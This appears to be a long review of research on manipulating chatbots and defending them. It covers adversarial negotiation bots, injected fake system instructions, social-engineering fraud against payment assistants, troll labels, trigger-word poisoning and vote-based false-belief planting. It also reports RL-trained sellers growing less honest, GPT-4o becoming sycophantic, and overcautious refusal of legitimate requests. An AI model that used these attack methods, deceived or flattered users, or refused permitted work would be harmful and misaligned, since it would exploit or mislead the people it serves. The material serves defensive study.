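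The table gives average scores over 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. In the first row, the reinforcement-trained bot plays against an unmodified copy of itself under the original rules.

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Bot's score | Opponent's advantage | Games where the opponent scored more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy of the bot, no attack | 5.05 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 45% |
| Saved closing lines | 5.65 | 6.84 | −1.19 | 36% |
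| Learned black-box attack | 7.11 | 4.79 | 2.32 | 69% |
| Lower-demand attack | 6.78 | 6.01 | 0.77 | 69% |
| Early-closing attack | 8.72 | 3.77 | 4.95 | 90% |
| Timed attack, saved lines while waiting | 8.62 | 2.92 | 5.70 | 90% |
| Timed attack, ordinary messages while waiting | 8.73 | 2.95 | 5.78 | 87% |

Malice clearly did more damage than ordinary self-interest. The learned attack gained an advantage of 2.32 points and the best white-box attack 5.78, compared with 0.05 for an equal opponent and about 0.7 for ordinary people. (The abstract of the paper describes a change from 2.68 to −5.76, but 2.68 is the bot's lead over the weaker imitator, so it is not the right starting point.)

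The learned attack cut the bot's average score per completed deal from about 6.5 to 4.79. The drop in its overall average, from 5.00 to 4.79, makes the attack look milder because the 5.00 includes the 24% of games that ended without agreement and scored zero.

Choosing when to start the early-closing attack added fairly little. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the turn at which it began, its advantage ranged from 4.84 to 5.52 depending on the turn, compared with 5.78 for the best timed attack. Reinforcement training protected the bot only partially. The learned attack gained 4.25 points against the imitator and 2.32 against the reinforcement-trained bot, but the best white-box attack was almost equally successful against both.

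### Training the bot against its attacker

Cheng and colleagues then used adversarial training. Altered examples prepared in advance do not work in a conversation, where the attacker's next message depends on the bot's reply, so they trained the bot against a live attacker instead. The objective was

$$\min_{\theta_{\text{bot}}}\; \max_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}\; \bigl(S_{\text{adv}} - S_{\text{bot}}\bigr)$$

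where $\theta_{\text{bot}}$ and $\theta_{\text{adv}}$ are the weights of the two networks. The inner part looks for the attacker with the largest advantage over the current bot, and the outer part looks for the bot that keeps this advantage as small as possible. The procedure approximates this by taking turns:

1. Play games and update the bot to do better against the current attacker.
2. Play games and update the attacker to do better against the new bot.
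3. Repeat until neither changes much.

The repetition is meant to keep the bot from learning to resist only one fixed set of tricks. But the bot trained only against the black-box attacker, so the white-box attacks could test whether the protection extended to unfamiliar methods. He and Glass did not run such a test on their negative training.

| Opponent | Advantage before | Advantage after | Reduction |
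|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned black-box attack (used in training) | 2.32 | −1.80 | 4.12 |
| Lower-demand attack | 0.77 | −1.77 | 2.54 |
| Timed attack, ordinary messages while waiting | 5.78 | 3.98 | 1.80 |
| Timed attack, saved lines while waiting | 5.70 | 3.93 | 1.77 |
| Saved closing lines | −1.19 | −2.66 | 1.47 |
| Early-closing attack | 4.95 | 4.52 | 0.43 |

The protection extended to every other attack, but very unevenly. The advantage from the most damaging attack fell from 5.78 to 3.98, but the early-closing attack hardly weakened and became the new worst case, so the largest known advantage fell only to 4.52. Robustness, which the paper defines as the lowest average score that any attack forced on the bot, rose from 2.92 to 4.07.

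Cheng and colleagues report that sentences that quickly end the conversation became much harder to find, and suggest that the retrained bot may have learned to detect slightly unnatural wording. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the early-closing attack, which uses such wording and still beat the bot in 81% of games. This may be because the reinforcement step rewards the bot for its words, while the attack exploits its decision module, but no experiment tested the two separately.

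The figure of −1.80 also makes the bot look safer than it was. A copy of the original bot that did not try to attack had an advantage of −0.13 against the retrained bot, so the attacker would have done better to stop attacking. The inner search had therefore not found the best available opponent, and −1.80 cannot be the worst case even for a black-box attacker. The paper also reports that the attacker with the −1.80 advantage still outscored the bot in 63% of games. Both figures can be right only if the bot won most of the remaining games by very large margins.

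The retrained bot did better in ordinary play. Against the unmodified copy, its average score rose from 5.00 to 6.64 and the rate of agreement from 76% to 92%. The paper reports no test of the retrained bot with people. In the earlier study, Lewis and colleagues found that people were less forgiving than other bots and often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn bot.

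### Bargaining with current language models

A recent experiment comes close to repeating the black-box attack on a language model. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a seller by reinforcement learning against a fixed buyer. Both started as Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In each round, they exchanged messages and each named a price, and they made a deal once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. The buyer had a private limit above which it would do better to buy elsewhere. With one of the two training methods, the average price ended up above this limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

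The seller's statements also became less honest, although its reward depended only on profit. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, the trained seller still got high prices, but in one test condition it closed 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. The messages apparently helped persuade the buyer to agree. The experiment used a small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

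Larger models without special training were much less effective attackers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain against copies of themselves, and told one side the other's limit. The informed side often made misleading statements, and a judge model rated the uninformed side as somewhat too trusting, yet the uninformed side got the better price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models can work out what a counterpart wants but do not reliably profit from it, and that opening offers largely determine the final deal. Bargaining between two unmodified models is therefore weak evidence of how either would do against a determined opponent.

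In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) set up a market with one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. A bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 rounds between two copies of GPT-5.1, neither side accepted a loss. The researchers then had a model generate about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles and gave them to the buyer. Some buyers got the seller to accept less than $4 by citing invented treaties or supposed technical limits on payment. The first 1,000 rounds suggest that losses in ordinary play are rare, probably below 0.3% of rounds, but they did not reveal that the seller could be exploited this way. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training covers tactics that work on people and misses those that people would find absurd.

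#### Instructions disguised as system messages

People who write prompts for a bargaining bot can find such weaknesses too. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe a competition they ran at MIT. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for agents that then held 180,098 negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract or a job offer. Friendly agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals, while assertive ones got better terms when they reached a deal.

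Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value for itself, used neither style alone. According to MIT's Sloan business school, it sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to final and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. It then rejected anything worse than the final offer listed. This method exploits a weakness of chatbots, which receive instructions and conversation in a single stream of text. Unlike the saved closing lines of 2019, it worked against many different opponents, so one person could write it once and share it.

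In an earlier version of the paper, with about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues report that opponents' ratings of the experience placed Inject+Voss in the bottom 4% of agents, which lowered its overall ranking. A customer who wants one cheap purchase would not care about those ratings. The best all-round agent prepared its position in detail before bargaining and had instructions to protect its plans from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, so an agent could guard private information and still cooperate.

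Newer models resist at least the simpler versions of this attack. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an earlier Microsoft project, tested fake credentials, psychological persuasion and injected instructions on buying agents. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, smaller or older models such as GPT-4o were very vulnerable to injected instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Vulnerability to persistent pressure may be harder to train away. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people easily exploited language models through manipulative prompts and repeated pressure, and a 2026 study in which models conceded where a person would have held out.

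#### Training a tougher bargainer

Training for profit can make a model more resistant to pressure, even without manipulative opponents in the training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on real product listings. For a completed deal, its reward was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

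where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $P$ the price and $C$ the seller's cost. Where a deal can benefit both sides, a reward of 1 means that the buyer paid only the seller's cost, and 0 means that it paid its whole budget. No deal also scores 0, and a bid above the budget scores −1. The seller in training had no particular personality. Afterwards, the researchers tested the buyer against sellers that begged, insulted it or refused nearly every offer.

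| Seller | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 30B buyer before training | 30B buyer after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Begging | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Insulting | 0.13 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Unyielding | 0.00 | −0.37 | 0.12 |

The paper attributes the weakness of general-purpose models against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". The table gives little support for this, since begging lowered GPT-5.4's reward by only 0.02 compared with a neutral seller. Stubbornness and insults lowered it far more. A reward of zero is not a serious harm, because a buyer who walks away keeps its money. The clearest harm was to the untrained 30B model, whose negative scores reflect bids above its own budget.

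The three hostile sellers followed fixed descriptions and did not learn from the buyer's mistakes, so they were easier opponents than an attacker optimised against the finished model. This training may therefore not generalise better than that of Cheng and colleagues, although it appears to. The experiment also included a more dependable protection for the seller. Ordinary program code intercepted any reply in which the seller went below its cost, so no buyer could talk it into a loss. The coffee seller at Microsoft evidently had no such check. A minimum price in code would have prevented every sale below $4, although it would not have helped the seller to get $7 instead of $4.01.

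### Social engineering with measured losses

An attacker can take only a limited amount by haggling over a price, but an agent with access to a payment account can lose much more, and to someone outside any sale. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could make payments and retrieve passwords in simulated apps. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, posed as a relative, colleague or official and could only send messages. The victim was the person whose money the assistant managed, rather than a shop whose chatbot was deceived by a customer, but the assistant also had to judge the story of a stranger who could adapt it.

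The researchers wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from fraud specialists. A typical attack began with a small request, such as money for parking, and moved on to larger ones. An attack succeeded if the assistant transferred money without authorisation or leaked sensitive information. The table covers the Chinese tasks. The last column shows the results when the attacker also inserted instructions to ignore the assistant's safety rules.

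| Model | Attack success rate | Average loss per task | Attack success rate with inserted instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | ¥0 | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | ¥1,207 | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 86.2% |
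| Qwen3-8B after adversarial training | 38.8% | ¥562 | 51.3% |

The largest loss in a single conversation exceeded ¥40,000. On the English tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose to 43.1% and Gemini 3.1's fell to 38.8%. Opus 4.6 did better when the attacker inserted instructions, perhaps because the crude command exposed the fraud. Testing only for such commands would have ranked these models quite differently from testing for plausible stories.

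Most models rarely checked the claims they were given. On average, the 11 untrained models verified about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, for example by contacting the relative in question. Attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where no such check was available. This suggests that an independent way to confirm a request is a better defense than a model's impression of the sender, although an accomplice who answers the call can defeat the check too.

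GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt scored almost perfectly, but it also refused many legitimate requests. He and colleagues gave the models requests from real contacts, all of which the assistant could have confirmed. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them without the safety prompt and 55% with it, so much of its resistance was indiscriminate caution.

Adversarial training gave a better balance. The researchers had an attacker model design new fraud attempts and keep notes on what had worked, while they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to resist. They rewarded the defender for checking claims as well as for refusing. Attack success on human-written tasks kept out of training fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the model refused only 5% of legitimate requests. With inserted instructions, attack success fell less, from 86.2% to 51.3%. As with the negotiation bot, training also protected against attacks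 that weren't used in it, but a large share of attacks still succeeded.

The model was harder to exploit when it had trained against a stronger attacker. In a smaller test, attacks on the trained model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 52.5% after training against a weaker attacker and 62.5% when the attacker could neither develop new tasks nor learn from experience. Automated attackers were still worse than people at designing a fraud. Against the untrained Qwen3-8B, human-written tasks succeeded 84.3% of the time and the best machine-written ones 31.3%, so an operator who relies on machine-written tests could greatly underestimate the danger. More training did not always help. Between the fifth and seventh rounds, the attack success rate rose from 40% to 45% and the model checked fewer claims, which is a reason to test each new version before releasing it.

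## BlenderBot 3 and learning from a public that includes trolls

An opponent who exploits a bargaining bot affects only their own conversations, but a malicious user of a chatbot that learns from its users can also change what it later tells everybody else. Microsoft ran into this problem in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young Americans and learned from the people it talked to. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began parroting users within hours and eventually produced racially charged messages of its own. Microsoft suspended the experiment and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. The Hacker News' *Microsoft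 says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that some of the tweets came from users who asked Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage came from what users taught Tay, though later researchers cite it as the standard warning.

### A public release with feedback buttons

Meta took the same risk deliberately in August 2022, when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that feedback from paid workers does not scale and may not reflect what the public wants to talk about. Users of the public website could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "rude". A safeguard classifier checked messages from both the user and the bot, and the bot changed the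 subject if the classifier flagged either.

These reactions did not change the bot immediately. Meta planned to retrain it in successive large batches, which left time to filter the data first. The researchers expected trolls among the users and, based on experiments with simulated trolls, planned to judge each user's whole record instead of each message separately.

### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

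Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task is to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from users who may be wrong or lying. Crowdworkers wrote the messages, half of them normally and half in ways meant to be hard to classify, for example by being offensive without swear words. A program simulated the trolls by changing some of the correct labels.

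Ju and colleagues describe each type of user with a matrix of probabilities:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} P_{00} & P_{10} \\ P_{01} & P_{11} \end{bmatrix}$$

Here 0 means safe and 1 means unsafe, and $P_{10}$ is the probability that the user labels an unsafe message as safe. A helper always labels correctly. A user who flips labels does so 80% of the time, and a "lazy" user picks a random label 80% of the time, which is wrong in half of those cases:

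$$P_{\text{helper}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \quad P_{\text{flipper}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix} \quad P_{\text{lazy}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, and the researchers used another 24 to decide when to stop training. They tested the classifier on 1,000 ordinary, correctly labelled messages. They weighted safe and unsafe messages equally, so random guessing would give an error of 50%.

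#### Carelessness and malice

When all the users were helpers, the classifier had an error of 4%. The error rose to 16% when half the users were lazy and to 31% when half were flippers. Malice appears to have raised the error more than twice as much as carelessness did, but the flippers also made about 40% of all labels wrong, compared with 20% for the lazy users.

That difference accounts for most of the gap. The lazy users added 12 points of error. If the added error is proportional to the number of wrong labels, twice as many should add 24 points and give an error of 28%, close to the 31% that Ju and colleagues measured. They also attribute the gap to the number of wrong labels. A malicious user who flipped 40% of labels at random would have the same matrix as a lazy user, so both would affect the classifier in the same way.

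Malice has a distinct effect when users choose which messages to mislabel. Ju and colleagues included users who mark everything as safe, users who mark everything as unsafe, and "gaslight trolls", who submit only disguised unsafe text and mark all of it as safe.

### Judging the message or the user

To find bad labels without knowing the truth, Ju and colleagues compared them with a model's predictions. The simplest version, per-example removal, works as follows:

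1. Divide the training messages into several parts.
2. For each part, train a model on the other parts and have it predict the labels of the part left out.
3. Discard every message for which the prediction and the user's label differ.
4. Train a model on what remains, use it to clean the validation messages in the same way, and then train the final classifier.

Per-user removal uses the same predictions but discards everything from any user whose labels disagree with them more than a set fraction of the time. This also discards correct labels from users who troll only some of the time. The combined method therefore removes everything from the worst users but only the messages with suspicious labels from everyone else.

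A fourth method gives each message a score that depends partly on its author's other messages:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x) \setminus x)$$

The trust score $f(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the user's label, and $g$ is the average trust score of the user's other messages, $U(x) \setminus x$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the message itself counts. Training excludes messages that score below a threshold.

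For an invented example, take a message that a user marks as safe and that the model considers 30% likely to be unsafe. Its own trust score is 0.7. The user's four other messages have trust scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the result is

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the method discards the message, even though the model's prediction matches its label. The same message from a user whose other labels average 0.9 would score 0.8 and be kept.

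The table shows the classifier's error after each method. In every row but the first, half the users are helpers. The last column shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

| Other half of the users | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Lazy users | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
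| Flippers | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Flippers with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method cut the error from 31% to 12% against flippers but raised it by one percentage point when all the users were honest. Adding information about the user to per-example removal lowered the error from 19% to 12% for flippers but left it at 8% for lazy users, so this information mattered much more against malice than against carelessness. Using it also requires a stable identity, because a troll who opened a new account for every message would have no record to check. SafetyMix does not cover that case.

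#### Why the filters backfired

Against gaslight trolls, the combined method raised the error from 21% to 28%. The filters rely on a model trained on the same contaminated data. Every disguised unsafe message in that data is labelled "safe", so the model has no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from, and it often rates an honest label as more likely to be wrong than a false one. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of what it discarded was correctly labelled. If the trolls had sent 100 messages, it would remove about 12 of them along with 29 good ones.

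The combined method found 63% of the trolls' messages, but by the same calculation it discarded about 30 good ones. Many of these were probably unsafe messages that helpers had marked correctly, which the classifier needed in order to learn what unsafe text looks like. But losing good messages cannot fully explain the errors, because per-user removal discarded only trolls' messages in this setting and still had the highest error, 38%. The 24 validation messages also contained false labels, which may have contributed, but the paper does not test this.

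One alternative, soft bootstrapping, keeps every message and trains the classifier towards a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction. This at least did not increase the error, which stayed at 21% with gaslight trolls and 4% with helpers only. But with flippers the error was 24%, twice that of the combined method.

The benchmark may understate what gaslight trolls can do. They made half of all labels wrong but caused less error than flippers, who made 40% wrong. The test used only ordinary messages, so it did not measure how often the classifier would miss the disguised text these trolls were teaching it to accept.

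### What Meta did with the real data

In Ju and colleagues' study of messages from the public release, crowdworkers judged 31% of human messages to be poor. They judged 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of all human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Most of the poor messages had other faults, such as making no sense or ignoring the bot. In a sample of 527 messages from 81 conversations, the soft user score identified poor messages better than a filter that looked at each message separately.

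In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used a much larger collection of conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. About 30% of participants had conversations that were adversarial or toxic. Crowdworkers then rated a sample of the messages, including replies that users had already voted on.

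| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human messages rated good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Bot replies rated good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot replies rated inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Replies with a thumbs up that raters also called good | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Replies that users marked inappropriate but raters called good | 44.0% | 50.0% |

People in adversarial conversations wrote far worse messages, but their votes were only somewhat less reliable. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the feedback was genuine even in these conversations. Votes from ordinary users were also noisy. Raters saw nothing wrong with 44% of the replies these users had marked as inappropriate.

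#### Filtering votes or paying for labels

The researchers used the votes to train a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether a person would rate a reply as good. Trained on 94,428 votes from the public, it was 80.7% accurate, and per-user removal raised this to 82.0%. Using labels from paid crowdworkers instead helped much more than this filtering. A reward model trained on 22,928 of these labels, about a quarter as many as the public votes, was 88.8% accurate. Adding the filtered public votes raised this only to 89.2%.

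For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues had the reward model and a safety classifier label the bot's replies in the collected conversations. They then trained the chatbot to make good replies more probable and bad ones less probable. They discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. This test used only conversations the researchers considered safe, so the improvement mainly applies to well-behaved users.

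In experiments on a smaller version with three billion parameters, training the bot to imitate the human side of the conversations lowered its quality score from 83.3% to 79.0%. Learning from the reward model's labels raised the score to 90.4% but did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model captured many things besides safety, and that some replies it labeled as good were unsafe.

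The model was trained directly to give safe replies. It learned to change the subject after an unsafe exchange, and a penalty discouraged it from doing so in harmless conversations. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the quality score was still 90.4%. Without the penalty and with just one stock phrase, the model changed the subject so often that its quality score fell to 39.7%, a severe case of false refusal. The safety figures are probably too high, because the same classifier selected the training examples and graded the result.

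#### Attackers who adapt to the bot

Before BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues had found that training a classifier on real attacks helps it stop them. For *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021), they asked crowdworkers to goad chatbots into offensive replies. The workers got better with practice, and sensitive questions worked better than obvious profanity. In a test with 180 such conversations, an earlier BlenderBot gave a safe reply only 55% of the time. Adding a classifier trained on these attacks raised this to 94.4%. Bots with a classifier scored between 97.8% and 98.3% on a test the paper calls non-adversarial, which used openly toxic comments from Wikipedia. Comparing the two tests therefore shows how bots handle skilled provocation and clumsy abuse, but shows little about how they respond to polite users.

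### Poisoning a bot through its own conversations

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens to honest users when a chatbot trains on conversations with malicious users. Other chatbots played both kinds of user. The targets were a small bot that the researchers trained and an early, 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. Both learned to imitate the users' side of the conversation.

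When 1% of conversations contained abuse, almost none of the replies to polite messages became toxic. At 30%, the small bot gave toxic replies to 22% of polite messages and BlenderBot to 7.6%. The rates were much higher when the new message was toxic. A poisoning rate of 30% is close to the share of BlenderBot 3's participants who had adversarial conversations, although few of them were probably trying to teach the bot anything.

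Weeks and colleagues then used a classifier to remove toxic messages from the training data. They tested this filter against an attacker who didn't disguise the abuse and one who replaced words with synonyms until a different toxicity classifier no longer flagged it. The table shows the share of toxic messages that drew a toxic reply when 30% of conversations were poisoned.

| Defence | Small bot, plain attacker | Small bot, adaptive attacker | BlenderBot, plain attacker | BlenderBot, adaptive attacker |
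|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% | 40.1% | 33.8% |
| Filter before training | 5.9% | 36.7% | 2.2% | 15.8% |
| Filter before training and on replies | 5.4% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 13.7% |

The synonyms made the attack slightly weaker against an undefended chatbot but far more effective against one with a filter. An operator who tested the filter only with plain abuse would have thought it had nearly solved the problem. The attacker did not need access to the operator's classifier, and it is realistic to assume that someone attacking a public chatbot would not have it.

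A targeted version of the attack was harder to notice. The malicious users followed a chosen trigger word with an insult, so the bot learned to associate the two. When 30% of conversations were poisoned and the insults were rather repetitive, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 99.5% of messages that contained the word and 0.6% of polite messages without it. Filtering the training data almost eliminated this attack, and even an adaptive attacker achieved a toxic reply rate of only 2.8%. Weeks and colleagues did not model user accounts, so their results do not show whether checking each user's record would have helped.

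### Planting a false claim with votes

All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the models in them are now outdated. More recently, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users' votes can change what a language model states as fact. The attacker could only type prompts and vote replies up or down, as any customer can. An attacker with only this access cannot write the reply that goes into the training data, so they first have to get the model to produce it.

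The attacker sends a request that makes the model about equally likely to state the truth or the falsehood, and then approves only the falsehood. The model must sometimes state the falsehood for the attacker to have anything to approve, but if it always did, approval would change little. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, gave the desired false statement in 43% of attempts, but the researchers could train only open models with about seven billion parameters.

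Their main training method minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1 - \sigma\bigl(\beta f\,(r - z_0)\bigr)\bigr], \qquad r = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}$$

where $f$ is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The quantity $r$ compares the probability of the reply under the model in training, $p_{\text{new}}$, with its probability under the original model, $p_{\text{old}}$. $z_0$ is a baseline, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as approved replies become more probable, whether or not they are true.

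With 200 malicious votes among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an imaginary animal in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Diluting the malicious votes barely helped, and with 100 of them among 10,000 honest ones, the rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push in one direction, while honest votes concern other subjects and do not cancel them. In SafetyMix, by contrast, helpers and trolls labelled the same kind of message, so the share of wrong labels mattered.

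The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Even with 2,000 malicious votes among 5,000, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 among 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. It was easier to make the model write insecure code, which appeared in 60% of free-form answers with only 200 malicious votes. The model could already write the code both safely and unsafely, so the votes only had to make the unsafe way more likely.

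An attacker who could write training examples directly got a false answer to 93% of open questions, so ordinary users, who can't do this, are at a real disadvantage. The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the false option appeared in about 11% of two-option answers and 5% of free ones. The 11% is far below the 65% in the main results, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

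The threshold may be higher. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that an attacker has to corrupt at least 5% of human feedback, which may be impractical. In the diluted test by Hillel and colleagues, 1% was enough, but choosing between two given statements is an easy test to corrupt. An operator could also look for accounts that submit many similar requests and always approve the same claim. Hillel and colleagues did not test this defense, and an attacker could spread the votes over several accounts.

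#### Defences with trusted labels

Telling malice from honest disagreement remains difficult. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that feedback is noisy even without an attacker, because the judgements are hard and annotators differ systematically. A small set of labels from trusted people could give the filter a reference point outside the contaminated data, which SafetyMix's filters lacked. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a few clean labels this way to correct a reward model. In selected examples from the paper, chatbots trained with the corrected model refused disguised harmful requests, while those trained with ordinary reward models did not. However, the method targets noise in individual labels rather than a coordinated campaign.

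*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) presents a mathematical method for certifying a system's robustness against an attacker who adapts while the system learns. Its test on human feedback used a simple linear reward model, so the method is still far from protecting a full chatbot.

### Harm from honest approval

Some users sincerely approve of things the operator has forbidden. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real log in which a user responds positively after getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. Approval from people with no bad intent can do damage on a larger scale. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

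OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives part of the explanation. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so they are only a likely contributor.

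The same preference also made the problem harder to detect. In a trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's instructions and then restored the previous version, which took about another day.

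Filtering out trolls would not have helped here, because the voters had done nothing wrong. OpenAI instead added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking the launch of any model that behaves poorly, even if user trials look good.

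## Random typing noise, sent once by accident or thousands of times on purpose

A user who can't influence a chatbot's training can still send it the same request many times, with different typing errors each time, until one version works. The damage typing errors can do therefore depends on how often a single message with errors changes the outcome and how quickly the risk grows with retries.

### Misspelled mathematics questions

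The typing-error tests of 2017 and 2018 used small dialogue models, but instruction-trained models still have trouble with spelling. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics questions. They added three kinds of noise:

- Random punctuation marks, in amounts equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the question's length.
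- Real misspellings, taken from the edit history of Wikipedia.
- Typing errors that a program had placed in important words to make a model fail.

Real misspellings did the most harm. They lowered average accuracy by about 8%, and the loss hardly shrank when the researchers had a model answer each question up to 25 times and took the most common answer. Even with 25 answers, misspellings typically turned more than 10% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. Punctuation noise lowered individual models' accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points when they answered once, but with five answers the loss from the lightest noise almost disappeared for most models. A likely reason for the difference is that a stray comma leaves the words intact, while a misspelling changes the tokens that represent the word.

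The errors designed to cause failure did only slightly more harm than the lightest punctuation noise. This is weak evidence about malicious users, because the errors came from a ready-made collection and were not tailored to the six models. The different kinds of noise may also have altered different numbers of words.

### Reworded instructions for agents

Stronger models also react to wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, and the researchers calculated

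$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\; 1\right)$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the success rate with the original instructions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ the rate with the paraphrases. An agent that solved 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones would score 0.9.

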